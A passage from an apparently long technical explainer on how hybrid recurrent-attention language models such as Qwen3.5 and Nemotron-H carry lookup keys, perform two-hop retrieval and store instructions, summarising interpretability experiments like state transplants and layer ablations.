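| Output of any one of its three layers | 0.00 |
| Output of any other recurrent block | 0.00 |
| Address block's recurrent states | 0.99 |
| Recurrent states of layers 0–2 or 12–14 | 0.00 |
| Address block's input at the last token | 0.00 |

The last row is a control for the four attention layers before the Address block, any of which could have copied "banana" from the question to the last token. If one had done so in a usable form, copying the block's input should have redirected the answer. It didn't, so the request must have come through the states.

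The three recurrent blocks between the Encode and Address blocks still help prepare the Address block's output. That output redirected the answer when the researchers computed it with any one of these blocks left out, but not when they left out all three.

This gives a fairly complete account of how the model answers the question about mango. The Encode block converts each token into a form later layers can use. Layers 16 to 18 record "mango" in their recurrent states as the model processes the question and the start of the reply. At the last token, these layers retrieve it and add a vector to the residual stream. Layer 19 turns that vector into a query that matches mango's entry, then copies the information that leads to "wood". Zeng and colleagues found a similar arrangement in IBM's Granite 4.0 hybrids. In the largest Qwen3.5 models they tested, the Address block's function is spread across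 several blocks.

However, the state transplant shows only that the request is somewhere in the copied states, not which heads or directions hold it. According to the model card, each Gated DeltaNet layer has 32 value heads of dimension 128, so transplanting three layers copies about 1.6 million numbers.

It is also unclear whether Zeng and colleagues copied the short convolution's buffer of recent inputs. They describe copying the recurrent states but don't mention the buffer, which *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026), a study of how to transfer memory from one hybrid to another, treats as separate from the recurrent state. If they copied both, the buffer may have carried part of the request. If they left the buffer alone, the result is more impressive, because the buffer would still have contained the old key.

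The reply begins "The value of mango is", so the key, "mango", comes two tokens before the asterisks that end the prompt, within reach of a four-token convolution. The experiment therefore shows that recurrent layers can carry a request across a few tokens, but not that they would carry one across several paragraphs. If *Physics of Language Models* is right about their strength in short contexts, the task may suit them unusually well.

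### A key, a position or an answer?

Because both prompts in each pair have the same dictionary in the same order, the transplanted vector might contain the key "banana", the position of banana's entry (third in the list, say) or even banana's value. Any of the three would produce the same answer.

The recurrent layers are least likely to be passing the value itself to the reader. The reader's attention moves to banana's entry, which would be unnecessary if the reader already had the answer, and a model cut off just before the reader does no better than guessing. Position is harder to rule out. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) measures how much models use position to find items in a prompt. It gives Qwen3.5-4B a score of 0.72, within the range of ordinary transformers that use the same family of position encodings.

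Separating these possibilities requires prompts in which the key, the position and the value lead to different answers. *The Key Handoff* used such prompts on other hybrids and found that the attention layer receives mainly a key, with some information about position. It also traced how the key gets there in four hybrids and found that recurrent layers help carry it. These findings independently support the general account, although none of those four hybrids uses Gated DeltaNet.

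### How ordinary transformers form their queries

Transformers also encode what to look up before they retrieve it. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) ran a transplant much like Zeng and colleagues' on 18 transformers with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. In a typical case, the first prompt contained a question about the city in a story, and the second contained a different question about a different story. They copied the residual stream at the last token from the first prompt into the second.

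In Pythia-2.8B, the transplant had no effect before layer 13. Around layers 15 and 16, the model answered the first prompt's question using the second prompt's story. After layer 27, it gave the first prompt's answer. So for a few layers, the last token's vector represented the question but not yet its answer. The same happened in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, where the model kept at least 70 per cent of its usual probability for the right token.

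Variengien and Winsor used two different stories, so they could tell a request from an answer. Zeng and colleagues' shared dictionary can't do this by itself. On question answering, the effect appeared between 40 and 80 per cent of the way through the transformers. Layers 16 to 18 of Qwen3.5-9B fall within that range.

Hybrids differ from transformers mainly in which layers tell attention what to look up. In a transformer, attention heads have to bring this information to the last token. The closest comparison is *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), which tested GPT-2 Medium on prompts that listed three objects with their colours, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ended with a question about the colour of one. A few "content gatherer" heads attend from the last token to the object named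 in the question. They shape the queries of later heads, which copy the colour. When the researchers blocked the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6 to 35 per cent, about the same as picking one of the three colours at random. Blocking other heads in the same layers had no effect.

In Qwen3.5-9B, the Address block has the same role as the content gatherers. Both supply the request that a later attention head uses to compute its query, but the Address block gets it from a recurrent state, while the content gatherers get it by attending to the question.

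Queries can also steer attention away from a token. In GPT-2 small, Wang, Variengien and colleagues found heads that change the queries of later heads, so that the later heads attend less to a repeated name and more to the name that occurred once. Part of the signal is the repeated name's position, which is another reason to take the positional explanation seriously in hybrids.

*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for dividing the work as Qwen's models do. It defines a task that combines tracking whether a running count is odd or even with later looking up one bit. A hybrid modelled on Qwen3-Next can solve this task with a fixed number of written intermediate steps. Attention alone needs more steps as the input grows, and Gated DeltaNet alone has no comparable solution. The proof assumes limited numerical precision and concerns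 what the design can compute, so a trained model might not use this advantage.

### What the experiments leave open

A stricter test of the account would transplant only the reader's queries. Zeng and colleagues recalculated attention with altered queries but measured the effect on attention rather than on answers. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports such a transplant in a 70-billion-parameter Llama transformer. The researchers copied the query vectors of selected heads from a prompt that asked for a fruit into a prompt that asked for a vehicle from a different list. The model then chose the fruit from the second list in about 86 per cent of cases. Moving only one head's query often had too little effect, because other heads counteracted the change.

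Their results also suggest that prompt order matters. Moving the queries worked poorly when the question came before the list. The model had apparently marked each matching item as it read the list, so less searching remained afterwards. In Zeng and colleagues' prompts, the question always comes after the dictionary. A hybrid that reads the question first might work quite differently, since its recurrent layers could already hold "mango" when the entry for "mango" arrives. Jelassi and colleagues found that even pure Mamba did well at lookups when the question came first.

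The prompts are also much simpler than most real ones, because Zeng and colleagues wanted to separate retrieval from knowledge and reasoning. A real question may describe the item to retrieve without naming it, and the answer may be several tokens long. After producing the first token, the model has to work out which token of the answer comes next, and the experiments don't show whether the Address block helps with that.

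The circuit's parts are also large. Wang, Variengien and colleagues explained their task in GPT-2 small with 26 individual heads, while the Address block consists of three layers, none of which can redirect the answer alone. The study therefore doesn't show what each layer contributes. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* presents a method for splitting the space that queries and keys share into interpretable parts. Applying this method to the reader might show whether the Address block specifies a word, a category or a place in the list.

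No one appears to have published a reply or a replication. The nearest independent check is Borobia and colleagues' work on Qwen3.5-0.8B, the model in which Zeng and colleagues identified layer 15 as the first reader. Borobia and colleagues removed each layer in turn and measured the average loss on MMLU and a multiple-choice science test. Removing attention layer 15 did the most damage, followed by recurrent layer 0, where the Encode block begins. But removing a layer also removed its feed-forward network, so some of the damage may be unrelated to retrieval.

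## How do hybrids answer questions that need two lookups?

Suppose a prompt includes the sentences "The ball belongs to Alice" and "Alice is in the garden", and ends with "Where is the ball?" No sentence mentions both the ball and the garden, so the model has to find the ball's owner first and then use her name to find the place. Researchers call this a two-hop question.

In Zeng and colleagues' dictionary task, the question contained the key, "mango", so the recurrent layers only had to pass it on. Here the question doesn't mention the key, Alice, so the model has to find it, carry it to a layer that can use it, and look up a second fact with it, without writing out intermediate steps. A transformer can attempt a lookup in any layer, but a sequential hybrid has only a few attention layers.

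In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath traced such keys through five sequential hybrids, two parallel hybrids and five transformers. In the sequential hybrids, attention layers did most of the looking up, and recurrent layers helped carry the key to them. Some recurrent layers could also look up the second fact, but this had a small effect on the answer. None of the hybrids uses Gated DeltaNet, so the results apply only indirectly to Qwen3-Next, which does.

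### Telling a key from an answer or a position

The main experiment is a transplant between two stories of 17 facts each. The table shows the facts that matter.

| | First story | Second story |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Where is the ball? | Where is the pen? |
| Ball's owner | Alice | someone with no stated place |
| Alice's place | office (line 14) | garden |
| Bob's place | not relevant | kitchen (line 14) |
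| Carol's place | not relevant | hall |
| Right answer | office | bedroom |

The researchers ran both stories, copied the residual stream at the last token of the first story into the same layer of the second, and let the model finish. The place that gains most from this depends on what the copied vector contained:

- If it contained the finished answer, "office" should gain.
- If it contained the key, Alice, "garden" should gain, because that is where Alice is in the second story.
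- If it contained the position of the deciding fact, line 14, "kitchen" should gain.

None of these predicts "hall", so "hall" serves as a baseline. The word "ball" alone can't produce an answer either, because the ball's owner in the second story has no stated place.

To measure the gains, the researchers used logits, the scores that a model gives to each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. Write Δℓ(c) for the change in the logit of place *c* when the vector from the first story replaces the original one. The effects of the key, the position and the finished answer are then

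κ = Δℓ(garden) − Δℓ(hall)

π = Δℓ(kitchen) − Δℓ(hall)

α = Δℓ(office) − Δℓ(hall)

Subtracting the change for "hall" removes any effect that raises or lowers the logits of all places equally. A difference in logits is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so κ = 1 means that the transplant multiplied the ratio of the probability of "garden" to that of "hall" by about 2.7. The researchers also rotated the places between these roles so that a model's bias toward a particular word wouldn't be mistaken for a lookup.

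Most of the experiments used three-letter codes that led to other codes or to numbers, instead of names and places. A second version used friends and apartment numbers. Models were included only if they answered at least 60 per cent of the unmodified prompts correctly, which excluded three hybrids (two Zamba2 models and Bamba) and the transformer OLMo 2. The results therefore describe how capable models answer two-hop questions and don't measure how common that ability is.

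### Where the key becomes an answer

NVIDIA's Nemotron-H-8B, the main model in the study, has 4 attention layers, 24 Mamba-2 layers and 24 feed-forward networks, which NVIDIA counts as separate layers. Its last two attention layers are 29 and 40.

The key effect grew over the layers before layer 40 and peaked at that layer's input, where κ was 1.13 and π was 0.36. The transplant there made "garden" about three times as likely relative to "hall", and "kitchen" about 1.4 times as likely. One layer later, κ had fallen below zero and α had jumped. So layer 40 takes in a vector that works mainly as the name "Alice" and outputs one that works as the answer "office".

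To see which layers were responsible for this change, the researchers added up the increases in α from one layer to the next. Attention layers accounted for 95 per cent of the total in Nemotron-H, although they make up only 4 of the 28 layers that can move information between tokens. Their share was between 88 and 96 per cent in the other four sequential hybrids. The measure can't detect any contribution from feed-forward networks, because these process the last token separately from the other tokens, so a transplant just before one has the same result as a transplant just after it.

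Kale and colleagues also trained a probe to read the key from the residual stream at the last token. In all five sequential hybrids, the probe's accuracy rose most across an attention layer (layer 29 in Nemotron-H), which would happen by chance about one time in 40,000. The simplest reading is that attention performs both lookups, with layer 29 finding Alice and layer 40 finding the place. However, the probe shows only the layer at which the name becomes readable at the last token, so an earlier layer might have found it at another position.

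The probe could still read the key after the layer that contributed most to the answer. It succeeded in 62 to 86 per cent of stories, depending on the model, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The name is therefore still present at the point where *The Key Handoff* describes the key as consumed, but the later layers can't do as much with it. The key effect disappeared completely on the main task in three hybrids with no later attention layers, including Nemotron-H, and fell only partly in models that had them.

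Transformers spread the second lookup over more layers. If pₗ is the share of the increase in α that falls on attention layer *l*, the effective number of attention layers involved is

exp(−Σₗ pₗ log pₗ)

The value is 1 if the whole increase happens in one layer and 2 if it is split equally between two. It was between 1.7 and 2.0 for the sequential hybrids, compared with 2.9 to 8.0 for models with attention in every layer. A hybrid therefore has fewer places where the second lookup can happen, and probably fewer backups if one fails.

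### Mostly a key, partly a position

The transplants in Qwen3.5 did not show whether attention receives a key or a position. These stories can separate the two, at least in other hybrids. In Nemotron-H, both the key and the position had an effect, but the key's was larger by 0.77 logits.

When the researchers kept the copied vector the same but moved Alice to a different place in the second story, her new place ranked first among seven candidates in 86 per cent of cases. In a harder test, where the key and the position favoured different places, the key's place ranked first in only 39 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent by chance. The copied vector often changes the scores without putting the key's place first, because its effect competes with that of everything the model has already computed about the pen.

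A preference for the key isn't universal. In the transformer Qwen2.5-7B, the two effects were almost equal at their peak, at 0.86 and 0.87.

### What the recurrent layers contribute

The key must get from the layer that retrieves it to the layer that uses it. The residual stream would preserve the key even without the recurrent layers in between, but those layers also add information about it.

To test whether this information matters, the researchers used two versions of the first story. The ball belonged to Alice in one and Bob in the other, and both had the same answer on the same line. They ran the Alice version but replaced the outputs of a few recurrent layers at the last token with those from the Bob version. They then copied the resulting vector into the second story, just before the layer that performs the second lookup. If those outputs carry the key, the model should favour the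 kitchen, where Bob is, over the garden.

The table shows how strong each lookup was after the swap, as a percentage of its strength when the researchers transplanted an unmodified vector for that name. For the swap, they chose recurrent layers that seemed to raise the key effect most, then repeated it with comparison layers that seemed to contribute almost nothing.

| Model | Layers swapped | Lookup of Bob | Lookup of Alice |
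|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | chosen | 31 | 10 |
| | comparison | 26 | 72 |
| Granite-H | chosen | 17 | 8 |
| | comparison | 2 | 99 |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | chosen | 39 | 70 |
| | comparison | 0 | 98 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | chosen | 51 | 30 |
| | comparison | 2 | 100 |

In three of the four models, the swap removed most of the lookup of Alice. Swapping outputs between two stories with the same key but different answers left the strength of the lookup almost unchanged, so the first result wasn't caused by general damage to the model.

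The evidence that these layers carry the whole key is weaker. The swap never produced more than about half of the lookup of Bob, so other parts of the model must supply some of the information. In Nemotron-H, swapping the comparison layers produced nearly as much of the lookup as swapping the chosen ones. After a swap, the residual stream probably contains a mixture of the two names, and a query computed from that mixture might match neither name well.

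The models also differ in how their layers divide this work. In Granite-H, replacing the output of layer 24 alone reduced the lookup of Alice to 18 per cent, while replacing the output of either of the other two chosen layers alone had almost no effect. In Nemotron-H and Nemotron 3 Nano, several layers contribute.

Attention layers 33 and 42 in Nemotron 3 Nano both use the key to look up the answer, and the key's effect partly recovers between them. To find the source of this recovery, the researchers disrupted the key before layer 33 but left the facts in the prompt intact. Some of the lookup survived at layer 42. Also replacing the output of recurrent layer 37 removed 64 per cent of what survived, while replacing the output of a nearby recurrent layer instead removed none. Restoring layer 37's original output recovered 57 per cent of the loss. A recurrent layer can therefore supply the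 key again after an attention layer has used it.

### Eight heads that use the key

Layer 40 of Nemotron-H has 32 attention heads. The researchers used separate examples to pick the eight that seemed most important, then recorded how each head's output changed when they transplanted the key. Adding only the eight heads' changes to an otherwise normal run of the second story reproduced essentially the whole effect of the transplant, while adding the other 24 heads' changes reproduced about 15 per cent. The eight heads also reproduced more of the effect than any of 255 random sets of eight.

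Holding all 32 heads at their normal outputs removed the effect. In Nemotron 3 Nano, the same intervention at layer 33 left 36 to 39 per cent of the effect, because layer 42 could still use the key. The top eight heads reproduced 93 to 96 per cent of the effect in Nemotron and 69 to 75 per cent in Granite-H, which uses more heads for the task.

These heads might just have copied "office" from the first story. To check, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with those from when the model read that story, and most of the key effect disappeared. The heads must therefore look up Alice's place in the story that the model is currently reading. This experiment also partly addresses a question Zeng and colleagues hadn't tested, how altered queries change the answer, though in different models.

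### A second lookup without attention

In Nemotron-H, five Mamba-2 layers follow the last attention layer. Their recurrent states may contain the link between Alice and the garden. If these layers can look up where Alice is themselves, changing that link in their states should change the answer.

The researchers replaced the states just before the last token with states from either a control prompt with the same facts or a prompt that swapped Alice's and Bob's places.

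| | Prompt under test | Control state | Exchanged state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | garden | garden | kitchen |
| Bob | kitchen | kitchen | garden |
| Carol | hall | hall | hall |
| Question | Where is the ball? | Where is the cup? | Where is the cup? |
| Answer | garden | hall | hall |

Both replacement prompts end with the question about the cup, which belongs to Carol, so if the states held a finished answer, it would be "hall" in both cases. The exchanged state should favour "kitchen" only if the model looks up Alice. The residual stream entering these layers and the buffers of their short convolutions still came from the prompt under test, so the effect must come from the recurrent states alone.

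If Δℓ now stands for the logit with the exchanged state minus the logit with the control state, the two scores are

σ_test = Δℓ(kitchen) − Δℓ(garden)

σ_own = Δℓ(kitchen) − Δℓ(hall)

In Nemotron-H, σ_test averaged 0.98, so the exchange multiplied the odds of "kitchen" against "garden" by about 2.7. The odds rose in all 200 stories. "Kitchen" also became about twice as likely relative to "hall". Exchanging two places irrelevant to the question changed the odds by a factor of only 1.06.

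**This rarely changes the model's top answer.** By the time these layers run, layer 40 has usually put "garden" several logits ahead. With a lead of four logits, for example, the odds are about 55 to 1 in favour of "garden", and the exchange would reduce them to about 20 to 1. The exchanged state lowered Nemotron-H's accuracy by only 2.8 percentage points compared with the control state, from about 69 per cent. When the researchers left out layer 40's contribution at the last token, the exchange had a larger effect, making "kitchen" the top answer in an extra 22 per cent of stories.

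The recurrent layers look up the fact by its key, as a matrix state should. In the replacement state, the researchers kept Alice linked to the kitchen but moved that fact to another line and put a different place on Alice's old line. The kitchen gained 1.9 times as much in odds as the place on the old line, and it gained more in 98 per cent of stories.

The finding contradicts Michalak and Abreu's conclusion that recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval, since the intervention changed only recurrent states. But the contribution is small in normal use. When the researchers replaced the last-token outputs of all five layers with average outputs, accuracy fell by 2.5 points, compared with 7.6 points for five earlier recurrent layers. Four of the seven hybrids they tested showed this second route. The route also depends on the type of answer, as Nemotron-H showed almost no such lookup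 when the places were room numbers. The length of the numbers in tokens doesn't explain this, and the researchers did not identify the cause.

### MiniMax's multi-hop problem

The models in these experiments could already answer most of the two-hop questions. MiniMax's experience suggests that hybrids may be worse than transformers at such questions, although the company has published little evidence for this.

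While developing MiniMax-Text-01, MiniMax found that models mixing lightning attention with softmax attention did as well as models using only softmax attention on standard benchmarks such as MMLU. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that at a larger scale the hybrids showed "clear deficits in complex multi-hop reasoning", but it gives no scores for this comparison and doesn't name the tests.

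MiniMax then designed smaller tests meant to predict the problem and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pre-training, writes in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (2025) that the company didn't know whether those tests would still predict real performance at a larger scale, or whether the hybrid had other hidden weaknesses. M2 has softmax attention in all 62 layers.

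One possible explanation is the wide spacing of the attention layers in MiniMax-Text-01. If each step of a multi-hop question needs a later attention layer than the step before, the model has few chances to complete the chain in order. Nemotron-H also does most of its second lookup in two attention layers. But MiniMax-Text-01 has ten attention layers, which ought to be enough for two or three lookups, and nobody seems to have traced a two-hop question through lightning attention, so I would treat this explanation as a guess.

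The change had other reasons besides multi-hop performance. Sun writes that linear attention was much more sensitive to low numerical precision. It also lacked mature software for reusing the stored state of a shared prompt and for speculative decoding, in which a model drafts several tokens and then checks them together. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, describes these as limits of current implementations rather than of every efficient design.

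### Why small models may not show the difference

A result in *Physics of Language Models* suggests why a weakness in something as basic as two lookups would appear only in large models. The study trained 64 transformers and purely recurrent models with between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters, most of them on a trillion tokens, and then gave them a very simple two-hop question.

The prompt, about 100 tokens long, states three people's birth years, such as "Ann was born in 1987". It then adds three statements like "Bob was born in the same year as Ann" and ends with an unfinished sentence about Bob's birth year. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3 per cent of the time, and almost every model scored within 5 points of that. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50 per cent, and most of their advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of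 unrelated text.

The difficulty is combining the facts. With no unrelated text, the same models correctly answered at least 99 per cent of questions about a directly stated birth year. Different wordings and worked examples didn't help. None of the hybrids tested became reliable either, whether the two kinds of layer were in sequence or side by side, at any of the several proportions of attention tried.

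These results look hard to reconcile with Nemotron-H, which answered 84 per cent of the main two-hop prompts in *The Key Handoff*. The two tasks differ in several ways:

| | *The Key Handoff* | *Physics of Language Models* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | released models that passed an accuracy test | models trained for the study, with no such selection |
| Facts per prompt | 17 | 6 |
| Link between facts | a code leads to another code, or an object to its owner | two people share a birth year |
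| Order of facts | mixed | birth years first, then the links |
| Correct if | the right answer ranks first of seven candidates | the generated text contains the right year |

The amount of training probably matters most. Llama-3.1-8B has the same shape as the study's 8-billion-parameter transformer, but Meta trained it on about 15 times as many tokens. Llama passed the accuracy test in *The Key Handoff*. This comparison is only suggestive because the tasks differ.

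If small models can't combine two facts, a hybrid and a transformer will both score near chance, and a gap could appear only once the transformer has learned the skill. This fits MiniMax's account that small hybrids looked fine and larger ones didn't, but MiniMax hasn't published the results needed to test this explanation.

In both studies, the model must answer immediately. If it first writes "The ball belongs to Alice", the problem becomes two single lookups. Each token it writes also gives it another pass through all its attention layers. A hybrid that reasons in writing may therefore avoid much of the weakness. MiniMax doesn't say whether its multi-hop tests allowed written reasoning.

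### Retrieval heads and the attempts to convert M2

MiniMax also tried to make M2 cheaper to run after starting its training with full attention. It replaced some of the full attention with attention over a window of recent tokens, then continued training for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. These versions had no recurrent layers, and after pre-training they scored lower than the full-attention model on some tests.

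| Test | Full attention | Partly windowed attention |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Retrieving several items, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Retrieving several items, 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| Finding the most common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding the most common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translation learned from the prompt (first direction) | 60.0 | 45.0 |
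| Translation learned from the prompt (second direction) | 44.8 | 27.2 |

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* also reports worse multi-hop reasoning, but its table has no separate score for it. The results are also a poor guide to lightning attention, because MiniMax had earlier found that a hybrid with lightning attention did far better on needle-in-a-haystack tests than one with windowed attention.

Sun gives an explanation in terms of circuits. MiniMax found that many long-range attention patterns, including those of retrieval heads and induction heads, formed early in pre-training and that continued training could hardly change them. If such a head is then restricted to a window of recent tokens, it can no longer perform its function, and other heads don't easily replace it. Developers could keep full attention for the important heads, but Sun considers it nearly impossible to find them all.

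Bick et al. and Tan et al. had more success with this approach, keeping small sets of retrieval heads in transformers with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They ranked the heads mainly on single lookups, which could easily miss a head that matters only for the second step of a two-hop question. Good needle-in-a-haystack scores therefore don't show that a converted model can still combine facts.

Later work at MiniMax shows that continued training can preserve these abilities under a different design. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) started from a 109-billion-parameter model already trained on 2.6 trillion tokens with full attention. They added a small network that scores blocks of 128 tokens and selects 16 blocks for each query and group of heads, then trained the model on another 400 billion tokens. Each head can attend to at most 2,048 tokens at a time, drawn from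 anywhere in the text.

After further training on long texts, the converted model scored 72.1 on a set of tests at 128,000 tokens, compared with 72.0 for full attention. Variable tracking, in which a model follows a chain of assignments such as X = 5 and Y = X, is close to a multi-hop question. The conversion did little harm there, with a score of 96.8 compared with 97.8 for full attention.

A likely reason is that Lai and colleagues trained the selecting network to match the attention weights of the existing heads. A retrieval head could then keep searching for the same tokens, whereas a windowed head loses access to all distant tokens. Replacing attention with a recurrent layer is a larger change than either, because the new layer has to store the facts before it receives the query.

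MiniMax uses this sparse attention in M3, which it released in June 2026 with a context window of a million tokens. MiniMax reports that the design matched full attention on most capabilities. Sparse attention therefore lets MiniMax use less compute than full attention without returning to recurrent layers.

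## What does the recurrent state carry besides facts?

Prompts contain instructions as well as facts. An instruction such as "Answer only in French" affects every sentence that follows, so the model has to use it throughout the response rather than look it up once. The instruction enters both the KV cache and the recurrent states, so either could make the model follow it, but in most hybrids tested so far the recurrent state is mainly responsible.

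### Keeping one memory and dropping the other

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, split each prompt into a context and a query. After the model processed the context normally, they kept only the KV cache or only the recurrent states (including the short convolutions' buffers), then had the model process the query and generate an answer. Every layer worked normally on the query, so the model lacked only what the discarded memory would have carried over from the context.

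They mainly used Qwen3.5-4B, a sequential hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, and Falcon-H1-3B, a parallel hybrid with Mamba, and gave them four tasks:

- find a value in a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries
- name the item at a given position in a list of 4 to 10
- answer an English question after an instruction to use only one of 18 languages
- answer a neutral question after a description of a persona, such as a pirate or a robot

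The table gives scores in per cent. Another language model judged the personas.

| Task | Qwen: both kept | Qwen: cache only | Qwen: state only | Falcon: both kept | Falcon: cache only | Falcon: state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 100 | 89 | 0 | 100 | 64 | 0 |
| List position | 100 | 98 | 0 | 96 | 83 | 0 |
| Language | 97 | 1 | 70 | 94 | 1 | 79 |
| Persona | 69 | 14 | 49 | 71 | 6 | 28 |

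The models kept between 64 and 98 per cent of their normal retrieval accuracy with the cache alone, but retrieved nothing with the state alone. Picking a listed item at random would be right 10 to 25 per cent of the time, so the models apparently weren't even choosing among the items. Shorter dictionaries and lists didn't help, so the size of the state probably isn't why retrieval failed.

The reverse holds for instructions about language and persona. With the cache alone, the models followed these instructions only about 1 per cent of the time, even though the attention layers could still reach them.

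The recurrent layers may not have interpreted the instruction by themselves. The attention layers were active while the model read the context, so they may have helped compute what the recurrent layers then stored.

The researchers also kept the cache in only the lower half of Qwen3.5-4B's attention layers, and retrieval failed. This fits Zeng and colleagues' finding that layer 19, in the upper half, does the main lookup in the 9-billion-parameter version.

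### The value from one context, the language from another

Deleting a memory puts the model in a condition that never occurred in training, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined memories from two intact contexts. They paired the cache from context A with the recurrent states from context B, then asked for a value. For example, if A contains "mango=wood" and asks for answers in French, while B contains "mango=steel" and asks for German, the model answers in German and gives mango's value as "wood".

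In Qwen3.5-4B, the value followed the cache and the language followed the state in every example, including when the contexts were swapped. In Falcon-H1-3B, the same was true in 99 per cent of examples.

The same tests on other models gave broadly similar results. The last column shows how often the value followed the cache and the language followed the state in the same answer.

| Model | Language: state only | Language: cache only | Persona: state only | Persona: cache only | Mixed memories |
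|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62 | 1 | 63 | 8 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 83 | 8 | 66 | 31 | 95–96 |
| Kimi Linear | 77 | 0 | 80 | 14 | 98–100 |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B | 72 | 1 | 94 | 8 | 94–96 |
| Jamba2-3B | 55 | 7 | 75 | 36 | 90–92 |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 61 | 5 | 25 | 29 | 87–89 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 41 | 25 | 18 | 33 | 71–72 |

The value followed the cache every time in all seven models, and the language usually followed the state. Persona was less consistent. In the two larger Falcon models, the cache alone preserved persona better than the state alone.

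### Naming a language without using it

Afendulev and colleagues instructed a model to answer only in a particular language, such as French, then asked it in English to name the language it was using in one word. Answering "French" would show that the model could retrieve the instruction, and answering "Français" would show that it was also following it.

With only the cache, Qwen3.5-9B gave the English name 90 per cent of the time and the name in the requested language 5 per cent of the time. With only the state, these figures were 10 and 95 per cent. The cache therefore lets the model report an instruction it doesn't follow. A model already set to write French could reply "Français" without retrieving the instruction.

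Falcon-H1-3B didn't fit this pattern. With only the state, it named the language in either form at most 10 per cent of the time, even though it followed most language instructions in the larger test. The naming test used only 20 languages, so the larger test is better evidence.

These results can be reconciled with Zeng and colleagues' work. In their dictionary task, the recurrent state carried "mango", the key the model was about to look up. Here it carries the language the model is about to write. In both cases, the state holds something that shapes the next step, while the cache holds the entries the step may draw on. This is only my reading, which neither study tested.

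### Remembering words that weren't there

The recurrent state may contain something about a list even if it can't supply an item from it. Afendulev and colleagues borrowed a test from research on human memory. The model reads "bed, rest, pillow, dream, blanket, tired, night, snore, nap" and is asked whether the exact word "sleep" was in the list. The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers from each model.

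| Word in the question | Qwen3.5-4B: state only | Qwen3.5-4B: cache only | Falcon-H1-3B: state only | Falcon-H1-3B: cache only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the list | 98 | 71 | 72 | 71 |
| Not in the list, but related to it | 87 | 0 | 45 | 5 |
| Not in the list and unrelated | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Using only the recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B could identify words that fitted the list's theme but was poor at identifying whether a word had been on the list. Its low rate of "yes" answers for unrelated words shows that it wasn't simply answering "yes" to everything.

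This could happen because a matrix state sums its contents. Suppose the query for "sleep" overlaps by 0.3 with the key of each of nine related words, and their stored values share a component that marks them as list items. In an additive state, the query returns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 times that component. The query for a word that was in a list of unrelated words would return the component only once. Softmax attention would largely avoid this buildup, and the delta rule would shrink the total. Afendulev and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

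A second test used lists that contained both "sunflower" and "moonlight", and asked about "sunlight". Using only the state, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly answered "yes" in 32 per cent of cases, compared with 18 per cent when only the first part of the word was present, 5 per cent with only the second and 10 per cent with neither. If the effects of the two parts simply added up, the rate with both would be about 13 per cent. The higher observed rate suggests that the state keeps features of the words but not which features belonged together.

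The evidence from this second test is weaker. Qwen3.5-4B recognised only 53 per cent of the words that were in these lists. In Qwen3.5-27B, one part of the word caused errors as often as both parts did. Falcon-H1-7B answered "yes" to 68 per cent of unrelated words, so its errors reveal little about what the state stores.

### Removing whole groups of layers

The state's influence on language and style suggests that recurrent layers should matter for predicting ordinary text. Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Memory Pathways*, removed each kind of layer from Qwen3.5 and measured how much its prediction error rose. This error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct text.

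| Removed | Retrieval questions | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | +5.3 | +1.3 |
| Recurrent layers | +1.5 | +3.7 |

Borobia and colleagues found the same imbalance on Wikipedia text. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, removing the 18 recurrent layers raised perplexity from 7.6 to 268,337, while removing the six attention layers raised it to 625. In Falcon-H1-0.5B, removing the Mamba-2 parts raised perplexity from 5.6 to 295, while removing attention raised it to 17.7.

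The Qwen figures exaggerate the difference. Borobia and colleagues removed three times as many recurrent layers as attention layers, and they removed each layer's feed-forward network too. The recurrent group also includes layer 0, which matters far more than most layers. When they removed six layers at random, perplexity reached 204,370 in a trial that removed layer 0 but averaged 350 in the trials that kept it. By that comparison, the six attention layers were somewhat more important than six typical layers.

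In Zeng and colleagues' dictionary task, the first recurrent block didn't need to carry information between tokens, so layer 0 may also matter for reasons unrelated to memory.

Falcon gives a fairer comparison because every block contains both attention and Mamba-2, and the feed-forward networks stayed in place when either was removed. Perplexity rose 53-fold without Mamba-2 and about threefold without attention.

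Standard benchmarks were much less informative. Removing either kind of layer from Qwen3.5-0.8B reduced its average score to about 20 per cent, and so did removing the same number of random layers. The effects did differ on HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday descriptions, where Qwen scored 34 per cent without attention and 27 per cent without the recurrent layers. Guessing would give 25 per cent. This agrees with Bick and colleagues' finding that a hybrid needs no attention heads for this test.

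### Limiting how the context reaches the question

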